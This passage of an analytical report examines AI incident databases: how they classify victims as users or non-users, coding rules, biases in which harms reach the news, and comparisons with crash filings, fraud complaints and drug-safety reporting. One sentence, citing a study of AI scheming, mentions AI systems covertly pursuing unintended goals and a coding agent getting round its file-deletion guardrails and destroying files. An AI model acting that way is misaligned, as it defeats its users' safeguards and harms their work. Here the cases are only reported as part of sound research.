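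The Fordham data shows a different pattern for the years up to October 2024. *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* places about half of the incidents in two harm categories, system safety (29.1 per cent) and physical harms (20.6 per cent). If "system safety" roughly matches MIT's domain 7, its share was higher than domain 7's 22 per cent in the older version of the AIID tracker. AIM may therefore have contained relatively more malfunctions and fewer scams than the AIID. These malfunctions did not necessarily harm users, because one of the study's six main themes was autonomous vehicles, which injure pedestrians and other drivers as well as passengers. The data also ends before AIM's fastest growth.

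### What the stakeholder and harm fields can show

AIM's list of affected stakeholders includes consumers, workers, children, women, businesses, government and the general public. It has no label for the system's user, and the other labels don't show whether the people harmed were users. For example, two entries dated 1 December 2026 list children. In one, parents from eight US states allege that Google's Gemini harms the education and well-being of pupils who use it at school. In the other, New Mexico alleges that xAI's chatbot Grok generated sexual images of real children. The children are users in the first case and victims of other people's use in the second.

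"Consumers" has the same problem. AIM applied it to investors whom scammers targeted with deepfake videos of the head of BSE, an Indian stock exchange, and to future passengers of Tesla's robotaxi. "Business" and "government" are better signs of a conflict, because organisations mostly appear in these entries as targets of cyberattacks or parties to a dispute.

Harm types do not show whether an incident is a user-level failure either, since anyone can suffer a psychological or financial injury. Combining fields helps a little. Most entries that involve chatbots and list psychological harm or physical injury are probably user-level failures. But a search for them would also return the Grok entry, because AIM gives it both the chatbot tag and the psychological harm label.

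Reading the entries is more reliable. Of 34 entries dated 24 and 25 April or 1 and 2 December 2026, AIM labelled 16 as incidents. Twelve are conflicts, including four cases of fake or unauthorised likenesses of actors and other people, three cyberattacks or image-abuse cases, and two disputes over training data. The Gemini lawsuit is mixed, because schools choose the software and pupils use it. Two entries are the successes that AIM misfiled as incidents, and one is about a robot that malfunctioned and hugged a student during a dance performance. None of the 16 is a clear case of a system failing the person who chose to use it.

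Sixteen incidents from four days cannot establish AIM's overall split, and one chatbot lawsuit in the same week would have changed the result. But the OECD's definition of an incident makes some of the lean toward conflicts among parties predictable. The definition includes breaches of intellectual property rights, so any lawsuit by a publisher or data company against an AI developer can qualify. It has no equivalent clause for everyday losses to users, such as wasted time or a wrong answer.

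### Six hundred labour incidents against 57

The choice of tracker and search method can change a count greatly. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched both trackers on 1 August 2024 for incidents affecting workers and found 600 in AIM and 57 in the AIID.

| | AIM | AIID |
|---|---|---|
| Material searched | US entries from January 2023 to August 2024 | The whole database of 721 incidents |
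| How incidents were found | AIM's automatic label "workers" | Seven keyword searches, then a decision on each match |
| Possible future harm | Included | Excluded |
| Result | 600 incidents with 6,744 news reports | 57 incidents, from 126 that matched a keyword |

AIM's number is larger even though it covers a much shorter period and only one country. The treatment of future harm explains part of the gap. AIM marked 35 per cent of the 600 as future threats, compared with 25 per cent for the database as a whole. Without those threats, about 390 remain.

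The labels explain more of the gap between the two counts. AIM's "workers" label covers people whose jobs AI systems change and people who build those systems, such as engineers under pressure to deliver. Ledford's AIID set excludes the internal affairs of AI companies, the administration of unemployment benefits and most deepfakes. It includes an incident only if a news report showed that AI had already contributed to harm or risk for people at work. Fewer than half of the keyword matches met this condition. At the same rate, about 175 of AIM's 390 entries would remain, still three times the AIID's figure. This calculation is only illustrative, because Ledford's set started from keyword matches and AIM's from automatic labels.

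The rest of the gap probably comes from AIM's larger intake and its repeats. Press interest also affects the count. Ledford notes that AIM's labour incidents concentrate in arts and entertainment, where the Hollywood strikes attracted heavy coverage. AIM listed workers as affected in 70 per cent of that sector's future threats. The 600 incidents are therefore a poor estimate of how many workers AI has harmed, and Ledford concludes that neither tracker can support policy on labour.

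Conflicts between an organisation and the people it manages are more common in the AIID than domain 6 of the MIT scheme suggests, because many of them fall under other headings in that scheme. Domain 6, which covers socioeconomic harm, holds at most about 3 per cent of the AIID, yet Ledford's 57 incidents made up 8 per cent of the database in 2024. Twenty-one of them matched the keyword "hiring", and a biased hiring tool would normally fall under discrimination, in the mixed group. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" concerned software that managers used to set workers' shifts. In these cases the employer is the principal and the worker bears the harm.

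## Studies that code who was harmed

AIM's "workers" label doesn't show whether the workers harmed were using the AI system. Some researchers have classified incident reports one by one according to who was harmed, and two of these studies reached opposite conclusions.

In *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2024), Julia De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues used language models to sort 639 incident reports by the type of harm, where it originated and who suffered it. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues classified 499 incidents by hand in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) and found that most harmed people who had not interacted with the system. According to their summary of the 2024 study, the vast majority of its incidents harmed the person interacting directly with the system. The summary gives neither a percentage nor a score for how well the language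 models agreed with human coders.

### A hand-coded set of generative AI incidents

Li and colleagues combined the AIID and AIAAIC and kept only incidents in which a generative AI system (one that produces text, images, audio or video) was at fault. They left out AIM because software curates it and its definition of an incident is broader. Two of them practised on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and met periodically to settle every disagreement. For each incident they recorded the system's type of output, up to two victims, up to two harms and every failure that contributed.

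Their codebook divides victims into two groups. "Interacting stakeholders" deal with the system directly and intentionally. They include individual users, people who use the system for an organisation, and the developers or deployers who created it. "Non-interacting stakeholders" have no direct or intentional dealings with the system. They include individuals such as the subject of a deepfake, organisations such as a magazine that unknowingly receives AI-written submissions, communities such as visual artists, and society as a whole.

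The paper charts the split between the groups without giving percentages. Li and colleagues describe the non-interacting share as "most" incidents in one passage and the "overwhelming majority" in another. They do count each type of harm. Harm to autonomy, which mainly covers impersonation and the loss of copyright or rights over one's likeness, was the most common, with 178 occurrences. All but one of these affected people or organisations other than the user. Political and economic harm occurred 106 times and fell on society in all but one case. Only reputational harm tended to fall on interacting stakeholders.

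The counts of failures allow a rough check on the claim that most of those harmed were non-users. Malicious use, meaning use of the system to hurt others, contributed to 198 incidents, or 40 per cent. Undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as publishing AI art where people expected a human artist, contributed to 80. Improper use, as when a professional fails to check the output, contributed to 23, and disputes over whether anyone had used AI at all contributed to 7. These four counts add up to 308, but the paper gives 301 for all use-related failures. If that total counts each incident once, at most seven incidents involved both malicious and undisclosed use, so one or the other contributed to at least 271 incidents, or 54 per cent. Nearly all the malicious cases have a victim other than the user, as do many of the undisclosed ones, although undisclosed use can also damage the reputation of the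 person or company caught doing it. The figures are consistent with most of those harmed being non-users, but they do not show that the majority was overwhelming.

Among stakeholders who interacted with the system, the most common failure was hallucination, in which the system presents false information as fact. Li and colleagues infer that testing a model's capabilities mostly protects its users, and that protecting everyone else also requires evaluating how people use the model. This supports the critics in the dispute over research priorities.

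It is hard to judge how reliable the victim codes are, because the paper reports no measure of how often the two coders disagreed before they reached consensus on every incident. Allmendinger and colleagues do report agreement on victims for their pooled set of 9,001 incidents, but their categories (individuals, groups, organisations, society and nature) don't show whether the victim was using the system.

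### Generative AI and older systems

Li and colleagues attribute the opposite findings to the kinds of AI studied. Velázquez and colleagues covered AI of all kinds and found that most harms were not malicious, whereas malicious use was the most common failure among the generative systems Li and colleagues studied. Both studies found that harm to autonomy was the most common type, but they disagree about who the victims were.

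As further evidence, they cite *Not My Voice!* (2024), in which Wiebke Hutiri, Orestis Papakyriakopoulos and Alice Xiang annotated 35 incidents involving speech generators from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, and found that most harms did not affect the person operating the generator. This is weak support for a claim about generative AI in general, because people who clone a voice usually clone somebody else's. The two studies also share two databases, so some incidents may appear in both.

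Within generative AI, failures also vary by type of output. Text systems account for 219 of the 499 incidents, and hallucination was common in these. For images, video, audio and systems that produce several types of output, malicious use was the most common failure. The more useful contrast may therefore be between tools for imitating people and assistants that answer questions. A dataset of only chatbot incidents would probably show a larger share of harmed users than Li and colleagues found.

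The technology probably cannot explain the whole gap. Let *g* be the generative share of a mixed dataset, and let *a* and *b* be the shares of generative and other incidents that harm users. The overall share is then:

user share = *ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*

Suppose that users are the victims in 80 per cent of all incidents in the mixed dataset and in 40 per cent of its generative incidents. If generative systems account for 30 per cent of the dataset, users must be the victims in 97 per cent of the remaining incidents. If generative systems account for only 10 per cent, the figure is still 84 per cent. These inputs are illustrative, but both results look too high for older AI systems, because few of their recorded victims were using the system in the ordinary sense. Those victims include pedestrians struck by self-driving cars, people arrested after false facial recognition matches, and applicants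 rejected by hiring software.

The difference in years does not explain the discrepancy either. The two papers appeared about a year apart, and Li and colleagues had excluded most of the older kinds of incident by restricting their dataset to generative AI. Velázquez and colleagues may instead have counted some people as interacting with a system when it only acted on them.

### The meaning of "interacting"

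Who counts as a user depends on the definition, as a 2025 incident at a high school near Baltimore shows. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Li and colleagues would exclude the case because the detector is not generative, but their rules for victims can still be applied to it. Under those rules, the school was the organisational user, and the student was an individual beyond the user because he did not choose to deal with the detector.

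Under a looser rule, the same student could count as interacting, because the detector examined his bag and raised an alarm about him with no other person in between. A language model asked whether the victim interacted directly with the system could reasonably answer yes.

The table applies both rules to this case and two others. The first column follows Li and colleagues' rules. The second follows one possible reading of "directly interacting", and Velázquez and colleagues may have applied the phrase differently.

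| Incident | Direct and intentional interaction, up to two victims | Any direct contact, one victim |
|---|---|---|
| A weapons detector mistakes a bag of chips for a gun, and police handcuff the student | The student, as a non-user | The student, as a person interacting with the system |
| A fraudster phones an employee in a cloned voice of the chief executive and obtains a transfer | The company and the chief executive, both as non-users | The employee who spoke to the cloned voice, as a person interacting with the system |
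| A lawyer files a brief with citations that a chatbot invented | The lawyer, as a user, and society, through damage to due process | The lawyer, as a person interacting with the system |

All three incidents count as harm to non-users in the first column and as harm to users in the second. In the fraud case, the columns differ because of the word "intentionally", since the employee talked to an AI-generated voice without knowing it. But no sensible reading of "interacting" includes a woman whose face somebody else puts into a pornographic video.

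### Two victims and the worst case

If coders may record two victims, the lawyer's brief counts once in each group, so the share of incidents that harmed a user and the share that harmed a non-user can add up to more than 100 per cent. A study could then find that most incidents harmed non-users even though a large minority, or in principle a majority, also harmed users. If coders may record only one victim, they must assign each such incident to one group.

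Another rule in the study favours non-users. When an incident had more than two harms, the coders kept the two most severe, judging severity by the scale of the affected stakeholder as well as the size of the possible harm. Harm to society therefore tends to outrank harm to a single user. Suppose a chatbot misleads its user, defames a named politician and spreads a falsehood during an election. The coders would probably keep the harms to the politician and to society and drop the harm to the user.

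Li and colleagues also coded the worst case when a report left it unclear whether anyone was harmed. In one incident a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down. Nobody could establish whether the advice was wrong, so the coders assumed it was and recorded her as a harmed user. The same rule probably applied more often to political fakes, which account for most of the 95 occurrences of political manipulation. A news report can show that a fake video of a candidate circulated, but rarely that it changed anyone's vote. The worst case for such a video is harm to society, a non-interacting victim.

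Allmendinger and colleagues were stricter about news reports, and first screened each AIM entry for whether harm had occurred. Applying that rule to the generative incidents would probably reduce the count of harms to society. Li and colleagues coded four attributes, but none identifies which entries depend on an imagined outcome, so a reader can't subtract those entries. Their coded dataset is public, however, so another team could recount it with one victim per incident or reread the political cases.

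### Incidents involving children

The study by Jiao and colleagues that describes the Baltimore case has the largest collection of incidents involving minors so far. It includes 1,331 incidents in which a person under 18 plausibly suffered harm or faced a credible risk of it. They took 1,143 from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. For each incident they recorded one harm to an individual child, one harm to a wider population and one main failure.

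Jiao and colleagues did not record whether the child was using the system, and they leave that to future work. Their categories of harm still allow an estimate of how often the child was. In 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, made fake nude images from ordinary photographs of female classmates, and boys and girls at the school saw them. Jiao and colleagues placed the case under representation and dignity because the harm came from how others saw the girls depicted, not from the girls' interaction with a system. They define psychological harm as arising from interaction with AI. Psychological harm is therefore a fair sign that the child was using the system, and sexual images and exploitation are a fair sign that the child was not.

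| Harm to the individual child | Incidents | Share of 1,331 | Likely position of the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualisation and sexual exploitation | 447 | 34% | Mostly non-users |
| Psychological harm | 409 | 31% | Mostly users |
| All other harms, and incidents without a code | 475 | 36% | Unclear |

By this estimate, children who used the system make up between 31 and 66 per cent of the victims, and children who did not make up between 34 and 69 per cent, so either group could be the majority. The unclear group contains strong examples of both. One user was a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot, a case the coders filed under physical harm because of the outcome. The cases involving non-users include a robotaxi that failed to stop for a school bus and a robot that knocked over a child in a shopping centre.

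In their study of generative AI, Li and colleagues recorded addiction, over-reliance and self-harm once each among 499 incidents. Jiao and colleagues recorded 79 cases of addiction or compulsive use and 69 of self-harm in their study of children. Children are probably more vulnerable to such harms, but the datasets also differ in scope. The child study includes social media recommendation systems and counts "episodes" as well as discrete events. Li and colleagues deliberately avoided speculating about harm that accumulates over time, which rarely makes the news.

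Most of the incidents come from AIM, which can count the same story several times, so both 409 and 447 may be too high. Jiao and colleagues also warn that one product can generate many incidents.

Their coders agreed moderately well. On a random sample of 150 incidents, Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the main failure, both below the usual threshold of 0.80 for firm conclusions. Cohen's kappa was only 0.58 for whether an incident was a worst case. The coders therefore had more trouble agreeing on whether harm had happened than on what kind it was, which adds to the doubts about worst-case coding in general.

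Jiao and colleagues also report that harm to one child is frequently linked to harm to a wider population, including children who never interacted with the system. The Almendralejo images, for example, spread through the girls' peer groups. But the codebook called for a population-level harm for every incident, and 1,329 of the 1,331 have one. Even the Character.AI death has the code "damage to public health". The figures therefore can't show how often harm to a user spreads to others.

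### Victims by age, race and political identity

*Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) examined 5,300 incident reports for intersectionality, the way overlapping identities such as age and gender change a person's exposure to harm. According to an automatically written digest of the study by the news aggregator PulseAugur, AI harms involve age and political identity as often as race and gender, and they can be up to three times greater for groups such as adolescent girls, lower-class people of colour and upper-class political elites.

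These groups do not correspond to users and non-users. An adolescent girl may be harmed as the user of a companion chatbot or as the subject of a fake image that a classmate made. Political elites are more clearly non-users, since many recorded incidents involve deepfakes of politicians, who had no part in making them. If such fakes explain the prominence of political identity, part of the pattern reflects misuse of AI against them. A person of colour arrested by police after a false facial recognition match is also a non-user, but in that case the system malfunctioned and the police were its users.

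Two of the researchers, Šćepanović and Quercia, also worked on the 2024 study that found that those harmed were mostly users. Quercia also co-wrote the paper by Allmendinger and colleagues, which cites Li and colleagues for the finding that victims are often third parties, groups or society rather than the system's users. The citation suggests that researchers close to the 2024 study accept harm to third parties as a major pattern in incident records, though it doesn't withdraw the earlier result.

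### Facts about incidents and effects of the codebook

The firmest finding is that in recorded incidents involving generative AI, people often use the system to hurt someone else. Coders would find the 198 malicious cases under almost any scheme, because it is usually clear from the report who attacked whom. At least for generative AI, then, the finding of harm to non-users doesn't depend on a choice of definition. It also fits the AIID's domain counts, in which malicious actors form the largest group.

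The size of the majority depends much more on the codebook. Two-victim coding, the preference for larger stakeholders and the worst-case rule each add non-users to the count, and together they may make a modest majority look overwhelming. The codebook may matter even more in the mixed dataset of 639 incidents, where which side has the majority could depend on whether a person whom a system scans, ranks or deceives counts as interacting with it. The claim that AI in general mostly harms its users is therefore less well supported than the claim that recorded misuse of generative AI mostly harms other people.

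Li and colleagues conclude that people who choose to use generative AI face relatively little risk, while those who do not choose it bear most of the harm. Their counts cannot establish this, because users could account for a small share of reported incidents and still be harmed in many unreported ones. They acknowledge that deepfakes may be over-represented and that people may conceal their use of AI at work or in their studies. Both biases would make users look safer than they are.

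### Harm to a non-user without a conflict

Harm to a non-user is only a proxy for a conflict among parties. The proxy works well for malicious use, where the user wants the outcome and the victim does not. It also works for the 86 generative AI incidents that involved problematic collection or use of data, many of which were conflicts between developers and artists, authors or people whose personal data the developers had taken.

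Who was harmed is a poor proxy for conflict when a system malfunctions and harms someone other than its user. Neither the Baltimore school nor the student wanted the detector to flag a bag of chips, yet a codebook that records only the victim groups the case with deepfake fraud. The same applies to the 2018 Uber crash and the lawyer's AI-invented citations. A more reliable system would have prevented all three, so counting them as conflicts makes conflict look more common than it is.

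Some non-users may also suffer harm without objecting or knowing about it. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of responsibility after AI harms, highlights AIID cases in which an expected controversy never arose. A count of public disputes would miss these cases, even though the parties' interests may have conflicted.

The opposite error occurs when a conflict harms a user, as with a companion chatbot tuned to keep people talking. Jiao and colleagues assigned 146 incidents mainly to over-reliance or misleadingly human-like design, and some of these may involve such a conflict. An online shop's chatbot that steers customers toward more expensive goods raises the same problem, and Li and colleagues would count both the customer and the shop as interacting stakeholders.

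The "interacting" group includes developers and deployers as well as users, so a company embarrassed in public by its chatbot and a person who follows the chatbot's bad advice are counted together. The share of harmed users is therefore smaller than the share of harmed interacting stakeholders, but the published text does not give the difference.

Jiao and colleagues recommend that mandatory incident reports state whether the child interacted with the system. Coders could then tell whether to count the child as a user or a non-user. To identify conflicts, they would also need to record whether anyone stood to gain from the harm. That would distinguish a deepfake scam from the Baltimore detector case, and a companion chatbot tuned to hold a child's attention from one that only got a fact wrong.

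## Which failures reach the news

Better classification can only improve existing records, and the OECD's *AI Incidents* page notes that many incidents never become public. People who distrust the counts are only partly right in their common assumption that the missing incidents are private cases of AI failing users and that public controversies are overrepresented in the record.

### Six filters between a harm and an entry

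Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters, all of which a harm must pass to enter a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise the AI failure behind it, and make a record that survives. That record then has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's scope.

Two invented cases show how differently the filters can work. In the first, a man asks a chatbot about leg pain. It tells him he has pulled a muscle, so he waits ten days before seeing a doctor, who finds a blood clot. In the second, a company's chatbot, which runs its own social network account, posts an insult about a religious group, and the post spreads within an hour.

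| Filter | Wrong medical answer | Offensive post |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | He knows he is ill, but may not know that the delay made it worse | Thousands of people see it at once |
| Attribution | The doctor treats a clot and has no reason to ask about a chatbot | The account carries the chatbot's name |
| Recording | The conversation stays in his account until he deletes it | Screenshots survive even if the company deletes the post |
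| Disclosure | He would have to tell a reporter, a lawyer or the public about his own health | The post is already public, and reporters ask the company to comment |
| Capture | A volunteer or a news monitor would have to find one small story | Many outlets cover it and mention AI in the headline |
| Scope | Fits easily, because he relied on the answer and suffered an injury | Doubtful, unless a report describes harm to someone |

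The medical case more clearly counts as an incident, but it will probably drop out long before an editor could judge it. The offensive post easily passes the first five filters and might fail only the last. It will often pass that one too, because the AIID accepts alleged harm and reporters covering an online outrage usually quote somebody who says the post did damage.

The post caused a public controversy, but it isn't clearly a conflict among parties, because neither the company nor its readers wanted the insult and nobody gained from it. Many people can see a failure that serves no one's interests, so a record with many controversies doesn't necessarily contain many conflicts.

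Mengesha and colleagues note that the biases at each stage multiply. A failure with a 90 per cent chance of passing each filter has a 53 per cent chance of reaching the database, while one with a 50 per cent chance at each has less than a 2 per cent chance. Nobody has measured the real chances, and they are unlikely to be independent, because one news story can help a case pass several filters at once. After press reports about chatbots and suicide, for example, a family might search a dead relative's phone and find conversations they would not otherwise have looked for.

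### Traits that raise and lower the chances

According to the same paper, a failure is more likely to be included when the harm is sudden, dramatic, new and clearly caused by AI, and when the victim is an individual who speaks English, has money or support, and is willing to talk. Failures in regulated sectors or on fashionable subjects are also more likely to be included. Harms that are slow, subtle or spread thinly over many people are much less likely to appear, especially when the victims are poor or remote and no institution keeps records. The chances are in between for cases of algorithmic bias that reach the courts, harms that academic surveys uncover, and terrorism-related incidents that governments keep quiet for national security reasons.

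These are the researchers' judgements, not measured probabilities, but other teams have reached similar conclusions. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for cases of AI systems covertly pursuing goals that their developers or deployers did not intend. They argue that news-based trackers favour incidents that are novel or emotive, tell a human story, or involve a measurable harm such as a death. Technical and niche incidents, such as a coding agent getting round its file-deletion guardrails and destroying important files, are less likely to appear. Jiao and colleagues likewise warn that their records of harm to children favour alarming, sudden and legally visible events over slow ones.

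The table below applies these traits to five failures.

| Failure | Kind | What helps it into the news | What keeps it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teenager's suicide after months of talking to a companion chatbot | Mainly user-level | A death, a named victim, saved messages, a family willing to speak | Private conversations, other possible causes |
| A wrong medical answer that a user acts on | User-level | A measurable injury, if anyone connects it with the chatbot | Private, with other possible causes |
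| A coding agent that deletes its user's files | User-level | AI is plainly the cause | Technical, usually a small loss |
| A fake video of a well-known politician | Conflict | Public, plainly AI, and fact-checkers look for it | Little, except doubt about the harm it did |
| A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes | Conflict | Lenders are regulated in many countries | Slow, diffuse and invisible to each applicant |

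Some failures of each kind are likely to reach the news, and others are not. Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring case set in a country where people don't speak English. The harm is real, but no single applicant can afford to pursue it and no journalist reports it. Eventually the lender replaces the model, and nobody identifies the pattern. The case is a conflict by the definitions used here, since the system serves the lender at the applicants' expense. It is at least as hard to see as a bad answer from a chatbot, because an applicant who loses a loan doesn't know how the model scored people in the next street.

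Severity also affects which failures of the same kind reach the news. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for records on chatbots and self-harm. Both matches for 2024 were individual suicides. Of the 12 for 2025, six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were reports of safety tests that had drawn harmful replies from chatbots, and three described general patterns. Conversations that a chatbot handled badly, but that led to no injury and caught no researcher's attention, are almost absent, although Mengesha and colleagues estimate that there are millions of them a year in the United States alone. The AIID probably holds a much larger share of the deaths than of the bad conversations.

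Slow harms sometimes reach the news. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of tax fraud against families. Many of their children went into foster care. The harm built up over years in a country where English is not the main language, and the database's editors could not tell when the algorithm's part in it began or when the damage ended. The scandal still became international news because it brought down the government. Political consequences can make up for almost every other disadvantage in getting coverage, but few slow harms have them.

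### Outlets, countries and delay

In 2024 the AIID's editors counted more than 3,300 reports from 1,200 web domains, an average of fewer than three per domain, so no single newspaper decides what the database contains. But *From Incidents to Insights*, which examined 962 AIID incidents and their 4,743 reports, found that nearly all the reports came from English-language media and that the database favours surprising or controversial cases. It also warns against using the number of reports on an incident to measure press attention, because that number depends on how many articles a few prolific contributors submitted.

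AIAAIC has a similar slant by country. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) attributes 46.9 per cent of its incidents to the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's population. Some of that gap must be real, because American companies build many of the systems and Americans adopted them early. But Our World in Data cautions that the AIID probably undercounts incidents most in places with less media coverage, and Allmendinger and colleagues expect databases that rely on the media to over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies.

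This geographic bias affects both kinds of failure. A chatbot that gives bad advice in Nairobi is less likely to be reported than one that does so in New York, and the same is true of a lender that uses a biased model. The bias would change the division between the two kinds only if some failures were more likely than others to be reported abroad. Fakes of international celebrities probably are, since foreign outlets recognise them.

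Reports also arrive late. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page defines reporting lag as the time between an incident and the publication of the first report. This does not include the further delay before the incident enters the database, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues put at days, weeks or even months. The Balkan scams took two or three years. To allow for such delays, the software that Mengesha and colleagues built excludes the most recent three months when it compares periods.

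An average lag between an incident and its first report would also cover only the failures that somebody reported. When editors had only a publication date to enter as the incident date, the calculated lag is zero, even if the harm went on for years before publication.

The delay is probably longer for private failures than for public ones. A fact-checker may write about a fake video the week someone posts it, but a user's death may become news only when relatives find the conversations or file a lawsuit. The count for the latest quarter therefore probably leans more towards public failures than it will in a few years, when more of the private ones have been reported.

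### Crash filings and fraud complaints against the trackers

A direct test of the trackers needs a count of harms that doesn't depend on the press, and one exists for self-driving vehicles. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report a crash if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash involved, for example, a pedestrian or cyclist, a trip to hospital, or specified property damage. This requirement replaces most of the six filters, because a crash can be counted even if nobody complains or no journalist finds it interesting.

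Mengesha and colleagues count 537 filings about self-driving crashes for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* gives the AI Incident Database's totals for the same years as 233 and 362. Crash filings from one country therefore outnumbered the database's incidents of every kind worldwide by more than two to one in 2024 and nearly three to one in 2025.

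The AIID must include only a small share of these crashes. Its group for vehicles, robots and medical devices gained 25 incidents between February and July 2026, a rate of about 50 a year. Even if all 50 were American self-driving crashes, that would be about one for every 20 filings in 2025.

The gap overstates how many failures the AIID misses, though, because an unknown share of the crashes in the filings are AI failures. For example, a company may file a report after a human driver rear-ends its robotaxi at a red light, even though the automated system did nothing wrong and the AIID's editors would not count AI as implicated. Two companies may also file on the same crash. Most filings involve property damage rather than injuries.

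Press attention doesn't follow the number of crashes either. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* lists Tesla as the deployer with the most AIID incidents, at 39, and the robotaxi company Cruise as seventh, with 12. Waymo, another robotaxi company, accounts for 68 per cent of the crash filings but is not in the top seven, so it had at most 12. The two counts cover different periods, and Tesla's cases mostly concern driver assistance. But Cruise was in the headlines after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, and one serious crash can draw more reporting than hundreds of minor ones. The same list gives OpenAI only 20 incidents, though ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users by January 2025, probably because a chatbot's mistakes are less visible to the public than a car crash.

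Fraud provides a second test, for a conflict among parties. In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for investment scams in which deepfakes cost Americans money that year and found 21 incidents, or about one for every 210 complaints. The complaints also cover only a fraction of the cases. Research for the US Federal Trade Commission, using surveys from 2005 to 2017, found that only about 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints.

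Some AIID records cover whole campaigns, so 21 records may involve more than 21 victims. Even so, the comparison contradicts the idea that trackers over-record conflicts in general. Scams are the largest group in the AIID, yet the database holds only a tiny fraction of them. A person who loses savings to a fake celebrity video also suffers in private, and may be just as embarrassed as someone who trusted a chatbot.

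No comparable count exists for bad answers from chatbots, so these tests can't show whether trackers more often miss harm to users or conflicts among parties. They do show that how likely a failure is to enter the AIID depends heavily on whether it produces a public event, which many conflicts do not.

There is almost no independent count of wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, documented two cases a year from 2022 to 2024, and the AIID search found six matching incidents for 2024. Both lists depend on cases that reached the press or the courts. Seven federal agencies ran about 60,000 facial recognition searches up to April 2023, but state and local police do most of the policing that uses facial recognition, and nobody keeps an inventory of their searches. An arrested person may never learn that software suggested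 their name, in which case the harm does not pass the attribution filter.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorts news articles by the MIT risk domains and compares coverage between the Global North and South, and between American outlets with different politics. Such a comparison can show that outlets give space to different risks, but judging whose coverage is closest to the real frequency of harm would require an outside count, such as the crash filings.

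### The drug-safety parallel

Drug regulators have dealt with underreporting for decades. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to a national agency, which looks for patterns in the reports. In a review published in the journal *Drug Safety* in 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir collected 37 studies from 12 countries estimating the share of side effects that went unreported. The median estimate was 94 per cent. For specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85 per cent, which makes them about two and a half times as likely to be reported as side effects overall.

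AI incident reporting probably misses more private failures than drug-safety reporting does. A doctor who sees an odd rash can check the patient's chart for medicines that might have caused it, but the chart won't list the chatbots the patient has consulted. Drug agencies also have a standing channel for reports, while *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which reviews nine safety-critical industries, notes that nobody has yet implemented AI incident reporting on a wide scale. Mengesha and colleagues list drug-safety registries among the sources that show harms directly, but the estimates of under-reporting suggest that even these registries' counts need correcting before anyone treats them as totals.

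Publicity can raise the number of reports even when the danger hasn't changed. In 2007 the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine sold in New Zealand, changed the tablet's inactive ingredients but kept the active one. The authorities had received 14 reports of side effects in the previous 30 years, according to a 2009 *BMJ* article by Kate Faasse, Tim Cundy and Keith Petrie. In the 18 months after the change, amid alarmed press and television coverage, they received more than 1,400, roughly 2,000 times the earlier yearly rate.

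Chatbot harms may be going through a milder version of this. TIME reports a rise in incidents of human-computer interaction, including "ChatGPT psychosis", a popular name for delusions that develop or worsen during long conversations with a chatbot. Once a harm has a name, relatives and doctors can recognise it, and reporters know to ask about it. Some of the new reports will describe real cases that people would previously have missed, while others will describe illnesses that would have developed anyway, and a count of reports can't separate the two. For now, the added reports probably raise the recorded share of user-level failures, contrary to the usual assumption that publicity favours conflicts.

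### Growing attention and fading novelty

As AI spreads, incident reports increase because more journalists cover AI, more volunteers look for incidents and more victims recognise what happened to them. But failures that happen every day stop being news, which lowers the count. The first lawyer to cite AI-invented cases made headlines around the world, while the five-hundredth may not be reported even locally.

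Reports about a drug can become less frequent as its novelty fades. In the 1980s J. C. P. Weber observed that reports about new anti-inflammatory drugs peaked around the end of their second year on the market and then declined, although doctors went on prescribing them. But in a 2014 analysis of 62 drugs that US regulators approved between 2006 and 2010, most did not follow this pattern.

The evidence for AI is thinner. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, grouped the AIID's reports by subject and plotted them by period. Reports about robots formed a prominent cluster from 2015 to 2018, then declined sharply as journalists turned to wider social effects such as predictive policing. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, coverage shifted to language models and deepfakes. Self-driving cars remained a distinct cluster throughout. The paper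 is student coursework that was not peer-reviewed, and Chen and colleagues interpreted the clusters by eye. They attribute a dip in 2022 to data collection, not to a real fall in incidents. But safer robots alone can't easily explain the decline in robot stories.

TIME's figures show a similar shift in more recent years. Reports of malicious use rose eightfold between 2022 and 2025, while reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. AI systems probably did not produce less misinformation that year. Editors may have come to find fake images less remarkable, or coders may have classified more fakes as scams. The fall in discrimination reports is more worrying, because cases of bias already have trouble passing the earlier filters, and a loss of press interest would remove one of the few ways they get counted.

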